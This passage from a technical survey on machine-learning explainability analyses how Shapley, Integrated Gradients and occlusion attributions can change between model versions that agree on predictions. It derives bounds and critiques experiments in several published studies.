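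The converse is false, because attributions can differ when the prediction is the same. Mougan and colleagues show this with the model f(x) = x1 + x2. In the training data, x1 is uniform between 0 and 1 and x2 is uniform between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The sum has the same triangular distribution between 1 and 3 in both datasets (the paper calls it uniform, which does not affect the argument). The attributions, measured from the training averages of 0.5 and 1.5, do not overlap. Those of x1 lie between −0.5 and 0.5 in the training data and between 0.5 and 1.5 in the new data. For example, the inputs (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) both give a prediction of 2, but their attributions are (0, 0) and (1, −1).

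Mougan and colleagues also report a simulation of this example with 50,000 samples, in which statistical tests detected a change in the attributions but not in the predictions. This result is consistent with a linear model. They say they used XGBoost trees in their synthetic experiments, but trees trained only on the original ranges would send every new case to the same leaves and return the same value for all of them.

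Mougan Navarro's thesis gives a counterexample with two models, which is closer to replacing one version with another. The models are linear, with the same intercept and swapped coefficients, as in replacement (1). If the two features are independent and have the same normal distribution, the models' predictions have the same distribution, but the spread of each feature's attributions differs between the models. Mougan and colleagues found the same pattern with nonlinear models, one fitted to x1²·x2 and the other to x1·x2².

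Matching output distributions are much weaker evidence than matching predictions. Over the four reference inputs, version A returns 4, 2, 0 and −2, and replacement (1) returns 4, 0, 2 and −2. The values are the same, but the predictions for the second and third inputs are swapped. A monitoring system that checks only the output distribution would miss the changes in both predictions and attributions.

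### Detecting a shift in explanations

Mougan and colleagues use attributions to detect when new data affect a deployed model, without the correct answers for those data. They compute attributions for the model's predictions on held-out familiar data and on the new data, then train a second classifier to tell from the attributions alone which set a case came from. The test statistic is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen new case above a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart.

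In a synthetic test, the researchers gradually increased the correlation between two features that had been independent in training. The table shows how closely several measures followed this increase and, in US income data, the growing share of a previously unseen ethnic group. Each entry is a correlation, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

| Measure | Synthetic data | Income data, logistic regression | Income data, XGBoost |
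|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The attribution detector did well in every test, but it had only a small lead over the Wasserstein distance, which compares the two distributions of predictions directly. These correlations also measure how steadily a score rises as a shift grows, not how often the method would raise a correct alarm. The detector has a clearer advantage in that its coefficients indicate which features are responsible. For a model trained on Californian data from 2014, the detector found the largest shift in Puerto Rico in 2018, with place of birth as the most important feature.

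The detector compares datasets under one model. If it were used to compare two versions on the same cases, it would miss a change in the baseline term alone, because its input contains the attributions but not that term. In replacement (2), every prediction rises by 1 and every attribution stays the same, so the AUC would be 0.5. Adding the baseline term to the input would not help, because φ_0 is the same for every case within a version, and even a negligible difference between versions could let a classifier separate them perfectly. It is better to compare the two baseline terms directly and use the detector only for changes in the attributions.

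## When does agreement between two versions limit the change in attributions?

Two versions can agree on the prediction and the baseline term while their attributions differ by any amount, as adding k·(x1 − x2) to model A showed. Bounding the change requires knowing how closely the versions agree on other inputs, and which inputs matter depends on the attribution method.

### The attribution of a difference

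When both versions use the same reference, the change in attributions from f_A to f_B equals the attributions of the difference function d = f_B − f_A. Earlier examples relied on this. The proof has two steps, which readers can check against the Shapley formula.

The marginal value function v(S) is an average of outputs on hybrid inputs. With a shared reference, both versions receive the same hybrid inputs, so v_B(S) − v_A(S) is the average of d on them, which is v_d(S). The same equality holds for the conditional value function, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values.

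Second, the Shapley formula multiplies differences in v by weights w(S) that depend only on the number of features. Subtracting version A's attribution from version B's therefore gives

Δφ_i = Σ w(S) · [v_d(S ∪ {i}) − v_d(S)] = φ_i(d).

The same argument works for any method that combines the values v(S) with fixed weights. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write Shapley values, occlusion and several other methods in this form. The argument also works for Integrated Gradients, because the gradient of d is the difference between the two models' gradients. It does not work for path-dependent TreeSHAP, which takes its branch weights from each tree. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), two trees with identical predictions have TreeSHAP attributions for x1 with opposite signs.

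Feature i's "step" after S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the rise in v when i is added to S. The Shapley weights are positive and sum to 1, so the change in feature i's attribution between versions, Δφ_i, is a weighted average of the changes in its steps and lies between the smallest and largest of them. Both the bound on the size of an attribution change and the consistency property follow from this.

### Twice the largest difference

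Suppose that the two versions differ by at most ε on every hybrid input for the case x. Each v_d(S) is an average of such differences, so it lies between −ε and ε. The change in a step is one of these values minus another, so it lies between −2ε and 2ε. The same limits apply to the weighted average of the changes:

|Δφ_i| ≤ 2ε.

A model with one feature can reach this bound. Let version A return 0.30 at the reference input and 0.60 at x, and let version B return 0.29 and 0.61. The versions never differ by more than 0.01, but the feature's attribution rises by 0.02, from 0.30 to 0.32.

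The closest published result is a theorem by Lin and colleagues, which limits the square root of the summed squares of all M attribution changes to 2√M times the largest difference between the models. The bound for single features implies this, because M changes of at most 2ε have squares that sum to at most 4Mε². For the marginal form, the theorem uses the largest difference over all possible inputs, while the derivation above needs only the largest difference over the hybrid inputs for one case. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative and often much larger than the changes in their experiments.

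The total absolute change can exceed 2ε with three features, but not with two. With two features, the total is |v_d({1, 2}) − v_d(∅)| if both attributions move in the same direction and |v_d({1}) − v_d({2})| if they move in opposite directions. Neither can exceed 2ε. With three features and a single reference input, suppose that d is ε on the hybrid that keeps all three explained values and on those that keep x1, x2 or both while replacing x3, and that d is −ε on the other hybrids. The attributions then change by 4ε/3, 4ε/3 and −2ε/3, so the total absolute change is 10ε/3.

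The bound is uninformative when the new version shifts every output by a similar amount. Adding 1 to model A gives ε = 1 and a limit of 2, although no attribution changes. A sharper bound uses the range of d. Every v_d(S) lies between the smallest and largest values of d on the hybrid inputs, so

|Δφ_i| ≤ max d − min d.

When the shift is constant, its range is zero, so the attributions stay the same. In the earlier logistic regression with twice as many positive cases, the log-odds rose by about 0.69 everywhere. If retraining instead raised the log-odds by between 0.64 and 0.74 on the hybrid inputs, no log-odds attribution could change by more than 0.10.

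Averaging over the reference also reduces the effect of rare disagreements. Suppose the reference has 100 inputs, the versions agree at x, and for every other set S they differ on only one of the 100 hybrids, by at most 0.5. Then every v_d(S) is within 0.005 of zero, and no attribution changes by more than 0.01.

These bounds apply to exact Shapley values. Permutation sampling preserves the 2ε bound if both versions use the same orders and the same reference inputs, because each sampled change is still one value of d minus another. Drawing new orders or reference inputs for each version adds sampling noise, which can exceed 2ε when the versions are nearly identical.

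### Agreement on real data

Developers usually compare two versions on test data made up of real cases, but marginal Shapley values also depend on hybrids that may resemble no real case. The earlier reference with only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) illustrates this difference when version A is 1 + 2·x1 + x2, as before, and version B is 1 + 3·x1.

| Input | Occurs in the data | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
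| (1, 1) | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) | Yes | −2 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | No | 2 | 4 |
| (−1, 1) | No | 0 | −2 |

A test on real cases would show no difference between the two versions' predictions. Yet at (1, 1) the marginal attributions change from 2 and 1 to 3 and 0, while the conditional attributions are 1.5 and 1.5 in both versions.

The conditional value function averages outputs only over cases that occur in the data. If the versions differ by at most ε on those cases, every v_d(S) lies between −ε and ε, and the 2ε bound follows as before. On this basis, Lin and colleagues distinguish the ordinary, weak form of implementation invariance from a strong form, in which agreement on realistic inputs guarantees the same attributions. Marginal Shapley values satisfy only the weak form, while conditional ones satisfy both.

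Lin and colleagues also treat the intermediate case in which some hybrids are realistic. Let q be the share of hybrids for a set S that fall in a region where the versions differ by at most ε, and let D be the largest difference possible anywhere. Then

|v_B(S) − v_A(S)| ≤ q·ε + (1 − q)·D.

Probabilities can differ by at most 1, so D = 1. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.307. If this bound holds for every S, it guarantees only that an attribution changes by no more than about 0.61. Lin and colleagues infer from their theorem that attributions should remain similar when developers accurately compress a model, for example by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer digits. For marginal attributions, the compressed model must also closely match the original on the hybrid inputs, and a high agreement rate on a test set does not establish that.

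*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that models can easily agree on real cases and differ elsewhere. The data manifold is the region of the input space where real cases lie. If features depend on one another, real cases satisfy constraints such as x1 − x2 = 0. Adding a multiple of x1 − x2 to a model then changes its formula but none of its outputs on real cases. If the other features determine a person's sex, one can also replace sex in the model with a formula that computes it from those features. The marginal attribution of sex becomes zero, although the model gives every real person the same output as before.

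One test of this used US census data and a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The network was then trained further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. The 98.5% probably refers to predicted classes, so the probabilities may have differed more. The conditional values also came from a second, trained model of the data. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but does not test the 2ε bound.

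Here the researchers removed the dependence on purpose. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes another deliberate case, in which researchers changed the outputs of racially biased models on inputs outside the data so that race received no attribution. Ordinary retraining can have a similar effect. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as dogs. If a new version no longer did this, its explanations for real dog photographs could change even if its outputs for real photographs did not, because an explainer that blacks out absent pixels would feed it such pictures.

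Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, explicitly warn that this instability may cause trouble when organizations periodically retrain their models. In one of their examples, x1 and x2 are two noisy copies of the same quantity, and x3 is independent of both. The models are

x1 + x2 + x3 and 2·x1 + x3.

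All averages are zero. If the noise in each copy has a standard deviation of 0.1, the models' outputs typically differ by about 0.14. But when x1 = x2 = 1, the marginal attributions of x1 and x2 change from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0. Reducing the noise brings the models' outputs closer on real data but does not reduce this shift. The conditional attributions stay close to 1 and 1.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove a bound on the typical change. Over the data distribution, the root-mean-square change in the conditional attributions, taking all features together, is at most the root-mean-square difference between the models' outputs. This bound has no factor of 2 and does not grow with the number of features, but the attributions for an individual case can still change by more than the average.

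Conditional attributions are more stable, but they can hide a difference between the models that can matter. They credit x2 even in the second model, 2·x1 + x3, which ignores it. If a sensor that supplies x2 fails, the first model's output will change and the second's will not. An auditor who wants to know whether the new version uses x2 should therefore use marginal attributions, even though they are less stable.

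The guarantee for the conditional form also assumes exact conditional expectations. If software estimates them with a generative model that produces unrealistic inputs, the attributions again depend on the two versions' outputs for those inputs.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients has no comparable protection from small differences in output, because it uses the model's slopes. A constructed example, which readers can check by differentiating, makes this clear. Let version B equal version A plus

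d(x1, x2) = ε · sin(k(x1 − x2)),

where k is any positive number. Since a sine lies between −1 and 1, the versions never differ by more than ε at any input. Let the reference be (0, 0) and the explained input (1, 1).

The straight line between these points consists of inputs with x1 = x2, where d is zero. But its slopes there are not zero. The derivative with respect to x1 is εk·cos(k(x1 − x2)), which equals εk on the line, and the derivative with respect to x2 is −εk. Integrated Gradients averages these slopes and multiplies them by the distance from the reference, which is 1 for each feature:

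Δφ_1 = εk and Δφ_2 = −εk.

For Shapley values, only the four hybrid inputs matter. At (0, 0) and (1, 1) the difference is zero, at (1, 0) it is ε·sin(k), and at (0, 1) it is −ε·sin(k). The Shapley changes are therefore ε·sin(k) for x1 and −ε·sin(k) for x2, which never exceed ε in size. With ε = 0.01, the attribution of x1 changes as follows:

| k | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
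| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0084 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.0054 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.0083 |

Local accuracy still holds in every row because the change for x2 is the exact opposite. More integration steps would not change the attributions, since the slopes are the same at every point on the line.

To limit the change in Integrated Gradients, the two versions must have similar gradients along the path. If their derivatives with respect to feature i differ by at most η at every point on it, then

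|Δφ_i| ≤ |x_i − r_i| · η.

Two versions can have similar gradients along the Integrated Gradients path and still have different Shapley values. Suppose the versions differ by c·x1·(x1 − x2)², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). This difference and its gradient are zero wherever x1 = x2, so Integrated Gradients gives both versions the same attributions. But the versions differ by c at the hybrid input (1, 0), which changes the Shapley values by c/2 for x1 and −c/2 for x2.

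Smooth networks may not contain anything as extreme as a function that oscillates a thousand times faster than a normal sine, but the underlying weakness is real. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers altered neural networks to produce gradient-based attributions of their choice. They cite the explanation that a network's gradients retain many degrees of freedom that an attacker can exploit.

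### Consistency limits the direction of a change

The bounds above limit how far an attribution can move. The consistency property of Lundberg and Lee concerns the direction. For versions A and B, it requires that if

v_B(S ∪ {i}) − v_B(S) ≥ v_A(S ∪ {i}) − v_A(S)

for every set S of other features, then φ_i(B) ≥ φ_i(A). In other words, if none of feature i's steps shrinks, its attribution must not fall. Shapley values satisfy this because Δφ_i is a weighted average of the changes in the steps, and an average of numbers that are zero or more cannot be negative.

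The consistency condition depends only on a feature's steps, so an attribution can fall while the prediction rises. Replacing model A with 1 + x1 + 3·x2 raises the prediction at (1, 1) from 4 to 5, but with the original four reference inputs, every step for x1 falls from 2 to 1, so its attribution falls too. Checking the condition can take many comparisons, because a model with M features has 2^(M−1) steps for each feature. With 20 features, that is 524,288 comparisons for a single attribution. In a linear or generalized additive model, all the marginal steps for a feature are equal, so one comparison is enough. If some steps grow and others shrink, the attribution can rise or fall without violating consistency.

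The two disease trees of Lundberg and colleagues satisfy the condition for cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the steps are:

| Step | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cough, fever unknown | 20 | 25 |
| Cough, fever known | 40 | 45 |
| Fever, cough unknown | 20 | 20 |
| Fever, cough known | 40 | 40 |

Both steps for cough grow by 5, so its Shapley value must rise by 5, while the value for fever must stay the same. The table also shows why the Saabas value for cough fell. The Saabas method uses only one step per feature, and the order of the splits determines which one. For cough, it uses the step of 40 with fever known in the first tree and the step of 25 with fever unknown in the second.

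Lundberg and colleagues found the same fault in gain, a common measure of a feature's importance over a whole dataset. Gain is the total reduction in error from a feature's splits. With equal numbers of patients in each leaf, cough's gain, measured by mean squared error, falls from 800 in the first tree to 625 in the second. Counting how often a tree splits on a feature is also inconsistent.

With the conditional value function, a larger coefficient need not mean larger steps. In the example where the data contained only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the coefficient of x1 rose from 2 in 1 + 2·x1 + x2 to 3 in 1 + 3·x1. The conditional steps of x1 at (1, 1) are the same in both versions, 3 if x1 becomes known first and 0 if x2 does. Consistency therefore requires the conditional attribution of x1 to stay at 1.5, even though the new version depends more strongly on x1.

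### The uniqueness theorem and its missing condition

Lundberg and Lee state that, for a given way of filling in absent features, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They conclude that any method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

The theorem adapts a result of 1985 by the economist Peyton Young about sharing gains among players. As *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) sets out, Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with three properties:

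- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total, as in local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group of others receive the same share.
- Strong monotonicity: a player's share does not fall if the amounts that player adds to each group grow or stay the same. Consistency is this property applied to features.

Young also showed that a weaker condition, marginality, can replace strong monotonicity. Marginality requires a player's share to depend only on that player's own steps. If a feature's steps are the same in two model versions, its attribution is too, even if the other features' steps change. Fever in the two trees is an example.

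Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they considered it redundant. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample showing that consistency does not imply symmetry. Lundberg and Lee's theorem is therefore false as stated, and van Batenburg proves the version that includes symmetry. Michiels and colleagues note that Sundararajan and Najmi had also claimed that uniqueness requires other properties.

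A simple counterexample is a method that reveals the features in one fixed order, the same for every model, and gives each feature its step, the change in the prediction when it is revealed. The steps add up to the prediction minus the baseline term, so local accuracy holds. Revealing a missing feature changes nothing, so it gets zero. If a feature's step doesn't shrink between versions in any order, its step in the fixed order doesn't shrink either, so consistency holds. But in the earlier product model, revealing x1 first gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, while their Shapley values are 1/2 each.

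When fever is revealed first in both disease trees, cough's attribution rises from 40 in the first to 45 in the second, as consistency requires. Saabas breaks consistency only because it reveals the features in a different order in each tree.

Any fixed weighting of the possible feature orders satisfies local accuracy and consistency, and the 2ε bound also applies if both versions use the same weights. Among these methods, only the Shapley values satisfy symmetry, which requires equal credit for features that play the same role.

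## How closely do prediction changes track attribution changes in experiments?

The change identity fixes only the signed sum of the attribution changes, so it does not determine whether cases with larger prediction changes also tend to have larger attribution changes. In experiments, this relationship has ranged from nonexistent to almost perfect. Much of the variation depends on whether researchers compared labels, accuracy or scores, and on which attribution method they used.

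### Forty-five replacements of small classifiers

In *Delta-Audit*, published in August 2025, Hemmat and Fatemi directly tested how closely prediction changes track attribution changes. They trained 45 pairs of scikit-learn classifiers, covering five model families, three changes per family and three datasets, and explained both versions in each pair on the same test cases. The datasets were breast tumour measurements (30 features), chemical analyses of wine (13 features) and small images of handwritten digits (64 pixels). Some changes, such as those to tree depth, affected what a model could learn. Others affected only the strength of regularization or the algorithm that did the calculation.

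The explainer was occlusion, which replaced each feature in turn with its training mean and with its median, then averaged the two results. Both explanations were for the class that version B predicted. The score was the model's decision function if scikit-learn provides one, and the log-odds otherwise.

For each pair, Hemmat and Fatemi calculated the correlation across test cases between the size of the prediction change, |Δf|, and the total absolute attribution change, Σ|Δφ_i|. They call this correlation behaviour–attribution coupling. The table gives averages over the nine pairs in each family, with the standard deviation of the correlation after the ± sign.

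| Model family | Correlation | Total absolute attribution change | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.17 ± 0.39 | 9.30 | 5.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.39 ± 0.40 | 4.24 | 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.42 ± 0.37 | 19.36 | 17.97 |
| Support vector classifier (SVC) | 0.44 ± 0.46 | 2.19 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.81 ± 0.32 | 36.23 | 29.61 |

The correlations vary about as much within model families as between them. Deepening gradient-boosted trees from three levels to five gave correlations of 0.04 on the wine data and 0.37 on the digits. Changing the SVC's kernel (the function that measures similarity between cases) from polynomial to radial gave a correlation of 0.998 on the tumour data.

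Occlusion itself can create some of this correlation. Each attribution is f(x) minus the output with feature i replaced, so

Δφ_i = Δf(x) − Δf(x with x_i replaced).

Occlusion subtracts the prediction with a feature replaced from the prediction at x, so a change in the prediction at x enters every attribution change. Suppose two versions of a model with 30 features give predictions that differ by 0.5 at x but agree whenever one or more features are replaced. Under occlusion, each of the 30 attributions changes by 0.5, for a total absolute change of 15. Shapley values with a single reference input would divide the 0.5 among the 30 features, for a total absolute change of 0.5.

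The choice of score probably adds to the large values for random forests and nearest neighbours. These classifiers have no decision function in scikit-learn, so their scores are log-odds, and Hemmat and Fatemi add 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. If all 100 trees in a forest vote for a class, its log-odds are about 20.7, but they fall to 4.6 if one fully grown tree switches its vote. A one-percentage-point change in probability thus moves the score by 16, and through occlusion it can move many attributions by the same amount. The largest total change in the study, 78.55, came from limiting a forest's trees to five levels on the tumour data. Shallow trees often have mixed leaves, which make unanimous votes rarer.

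Hemmat and Fatemi base their deployment rules on the correlation, the overlap between the two versions' ten most important features, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence is zero when each feature has the same share of the total absolute attribution in both versions.

- An update is benign, and safe to deploy, if the correlation is below 0.2, the attribution changes are in the smallest quarter, the overlap is above 0.9 and the conservation error is about zero.
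- A behaviour-aligned shift has a correlation above 0.6 and medium or large attribution changes. Developers should proceed if accuracy improves, after a short human check.
- A risky shift has a correlation below 0.2 with medium or large attribution changes, or a divergence above 0.15. Developers should investigate the features that changed most.

Hemmat and Fatemi present these thresholds only as defaults for standardized data with 13 to 64 features. Correlations between 0.2 and 0.6 have no category of their own, although three of the five family averages fall in that range. Small test sets also make the boundaries uncertain. The wine data have only 36 test cases, so a correlation of 0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.50.

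### A conservation error that includes the baseline

The rule for benign updates requires a conservation error near zero. This error is the average of |Σ Δφ_i − Δf(x)| over the test cases. Hemmat and Fatemi note that occlusion isn't additive, so they don't expect an error of zero. They recommend checking a high value with an additive method such as Integrated Gradients.

An additive method would not have zero error either. Under local accuracy, Σ Δφ_i = Δf(x) − Δφ_0, so the error equals |Δφ_0|, the size of the change in the baseline term. For example, in the earlier logistic regression with twice as many positive cases, no attribution changes but the error is 0.69, so the update would fail the test for a benign change.

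For logistic regression, the error in *Delta-Audit* consists entirely of this baseline change. The decision function is linear, so the occlusion attributions sum exactly to f(x) − f(r), where r contains the replacement values. The average error of 0.53 is therefore the average absolute change in f(r). In the other model families, the error combines the baseline change with changes in feature interactions.

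Subtracting the baseline change separates the two:

|Σ Δφ_i − [Δf(x) − Δφ_0]|.

This corrected error is zero for every exact method. For occlusion, it measures how much the interactions' contribution to the total has changed. Calculating it takes only one extra model output per version for each set of replacement values.

### Five pairs of identical models

Five of the 45 pairs have a conservation error of exactly zero and the same ten most important features in both versions. Hemmat and Fatemi call such updates "cosmetic" and treat the zeros as a check that their method can conserve changes perfectly. The settings suggest that versions A and B are simply the same model in these pairs.

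Three of the pairs are nearest-neighbour classifiers, one for each dataset. Version A lets scikit-learn choose its search algorithm, and version B uses a "ball tree". Both searches are exact, so they find the same neighbours except where distances tie.

The fourth pair is two SVCs on the tumour data with different settings for γ, the width parameter of the radial kernel. "Auto" sets γ to 1/M, where M is the number of features, and "scale" sets it to 1/(M × the variance of the data). Standardization gave every feature a variance of 1, so the two formulas give the same value. The values differ slightly on the digits data, where some pixels are blank in every image and so have no variance.

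The last pair is two versions of a random forest on the wine data. Each split considers a random subset of the M features, whose size is the square root of M in one version and the base-2 logarithm of M in the other. For 13 features, these are 3.61 and 3.70, which both round down to 3, so the two forests are identical when they use the same random seed. For the 30 features of the tumour data, the rules give 5 and 4, and switching between them changed the attributions by 54.14 in total.

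These identical pairs confirm that the code returns the same result twice, but they provide no evidence about real updates, because 0 = 0 holds for any explainer. They also lower the family averages. The correlation is undefined when nothing changes, but the random forest average must have counted it as zero, because the other eight pairs' correlations sum to 7.27, and dividing by nine gives the published average of 0.81. Without the identical pair, the average is 0.91. If the three identical nearest-neighbour pairs also counted as zero, the average for the other six is 0.63 instead of 0.42.

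The two settings of γ should also coincide on the wine data, yet Hemmat and Fatemi report a correlation of 0.956 there and list it among the large structural changes. A rounding difference in γ could produce this result, because correlation does not depend on scale. Prediction and attribution changes in the last decimal place can still correlate strongly, so a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the changes.

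### Models that predict the same label

Experiments can also keep the prediction the same and measure how much the explanations differ. In March 2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* did this on 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, credit and criminal justice. The study trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression, then kept only the test cases for which all five predicted the same class, an average of 68.3%.

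For each of these cases, the paper computed SHAP values for every model and the Spearman rank correlation between each pair of explanations, which is 1 when both put the features in the same order. The ten pairs of models gave 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.572, and 35.4% of the comparisons fell below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement. In 76.8% of them, at least one of the top three features differed.

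The average correlation depended strongly on the type of model. It was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In US census data, XGBoost typically relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that gave a person the same label.

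A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Agreement was only slightly higher between neural networks than between neural networks and other types of model. The paper attributes this to random differences in training and acknowledges that the result complicates the claim that model type drives disagreement.

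### Labels, scales and seeds

The 35.4% figure is good evidence that equal labels do not guarantee similar explanations. It is weaker evidence about models that predict equal probabilities, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both give a positive label. These two probabilities differ by more than 4.5 on the log-odds scale, so the attributions must have different sums unless the baseline terms differ by the same amount. Without the scores and baseline terms, readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement is required by local accuracy and how much comes from dividing the same total differently.

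The same ambiguity affects the paper's theorem that tree-based models with equal predictions converge to the same explanation, while a tree-based and a linear model do not if the data contain interactions. The proof for trees infers equal expected outputs from equal predictions, and equal SHAP values from those. This argument doesn't depend on the models being trees, so it would also make a tree and a linear model agree if "prediction" means the output that SHAP explains. The argument fails even for trees if "prediction" means only the label.

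The explainers may also have computed different quantities. The experiment used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, and the paper does not state the output scale or the reference data. With default settings, TreeSHAP explains log-odds for boosted trees and probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. It may also use the path-dependent value function, while Kernel SHAP uses the marginal one. These differences would lower the agreement between the tree-based models and logistic regression even if the models were similar. They could also help explain why random forests agreed less with the boosted models (0.59 to 0.61) than the boosted models did with each other (0.71 to 0.73).

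A smaller test with LIME is useful because LIME treats every type of model the same way. On five datasets, the average correlation was 0.658 between tree-based models and 0.580 between tree-based models and logistic regression. This gap of 0.078 compares with 0.261 for SHAP. The paper suggests that LIME's gap is smaller because its linear approximations hide differences between models. A mismatch between the two SHAP explainers would also make SHAP's gap larger than LIME's, and the choice of datasets might too.

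The controlled experiment that the paper calls its central empirical result compared models on 20 datasets with fixed training and test sets. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, while two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. The paper concludes that randomness in training contributes nothing to the disagreement. But XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for each tree, which leaves the seed almost nothing to randomize. If the experiment used these defaults, as the main study did, it probably compared identical models. The neural networks in the table are a better indication of how much retraining can change attributions, because their training does depend on the seed.

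Rank correlation gives the order of unimportant features as much weight as the order of important ones, which is a weakness when there are many features. Disagreement was more common in a text dataset with 856 features (61.4% of comparisons) than in a banknote dataset with four (12.3%). The paper explains this difference by the number of interactions in the data, but hundreds of near-zero attributions in more or less arbitrary order could also have contributed.

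To identify stable explanations, the paper proposes a reliability score for each case:

R(x) = the average rank correlation over all pairs of models that predict the same label for x.

An explanation with a score above 0.7 can be reported with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7 it is tentative, and below 0.5 no single model's explanation should count as definitive. In a test that calculated the score from four models and compared it with the fifth, the fifth agreed in 89.2% of high-scoring cases and 34.1% of low-scoring ones. The thresholds come from the same datasets as this test, and the paper describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees.

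The score R(x) can show that an explanation depends on the choice of model, but it can also be low just because the explainers use different scales or value functions. The paper's worked example, a defendant whom all five models predict to be high-risk, appears to contain an error. It gives a rank correlation of 0.30 between XGBoost and logistic regression, but the listed feature weights imply roughly 0.7.

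### Earlier studies of retraining and compression

Researchers had found unstable explanations in neural networks several years before. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained models with a different random seed, a different order of the training data or a different rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which of two models had produced it. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the consistency of that pair is

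1 − 2·|a − 0.5|.

An accuracy of 50% gives a consistency of 100%, and an accuracy of 97.5% gives 5%.

Their abstract reports a consistency of about 33% for deep models and 94% for kernel methods, but these figures come from different tasks. The first is for a DenseNet-121 network that detects fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, and the second is for a support vector machine that recognizes handwritten digits. On the digits, the deep models' SHAP explanations had a consistency between 0% and 22%, so the gap is larger on the same task.

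The support vector machine's stability is expected because its training problem has a single best solution, so reordering the data should produce nearly the same model. The low values for deep networks are harder to interpret. A classifier can perfectly separate two sets of explanations that differ by a small but regular amount, so a consistency of zero does not mean the explanations have nothing in common. Watson and colleagues also matched the networks only on overall accuracy, and two networks with the same accuracy can give different scores, and even different labels, for the same image.

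Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that a binary classifier's labels determine little about its gradients. For any binary classifier and any bounded, continuous function g that is differentiable almost everywhere, there is another classifier that assigns the same label to every input but has the gradients of g, except in an arbitrarily narrow band around the decision boundary. The construction adds a constant to g to make it positive where the label is positive and subtracts a constant to make it negative where the label is negative, which leaves the gradients unchanged.

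For example, suppose a model's score is x, and its label is positive when x is above zero. A second model's score is sin(50x) + 2 on the positive side and sin(50x) − 2 on the negative side, with the two pieces joined steeply near zero. Both models give the same labels, but the slope, which is 1 everywhere in the first, swings between −50 and 50 in the second. The scores also differ: at x = 0.5, they are 0.5 and about 1.87. The theorem therefore concerns models with equal labels, unlike the sine example for Integrated Gradients in the previous section, where the scores were nearly equal.

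Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks per dataset and compared the gradients of 24 at a time. Some networks differed only in their random seed, and others only in a single training case. The table gives the share of the five most important features that two explanations had in common. For comparison, the second column gives this share for two different cases explained by the same network.

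| Dataset | Different cases, same network | Same case, different seeds | Same case, one training case changed | Test cases with any disagreement on the label, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 57.0% |
| US census income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 8.7% |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 6.0% |
| Warfarin dose | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 9.8% |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.2% |

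Agreement on labels was a poor guide to agreement on gradients. The networks disagreed on the labels of similarly few cases in both datasets, but the overlap between important features was 0.12 for the seizure data and 0.83 for the census data. For seizures, two networks' explanations of the same case were no more alike than one network's explanations of two different cases. Averaging several networks made the gradients more stable and, on average, roughly doubled their agreement on key measures.

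The change identity does not constrain gradients, because they are not additive attributions. They have no baseline term and need not sum to any particular value.

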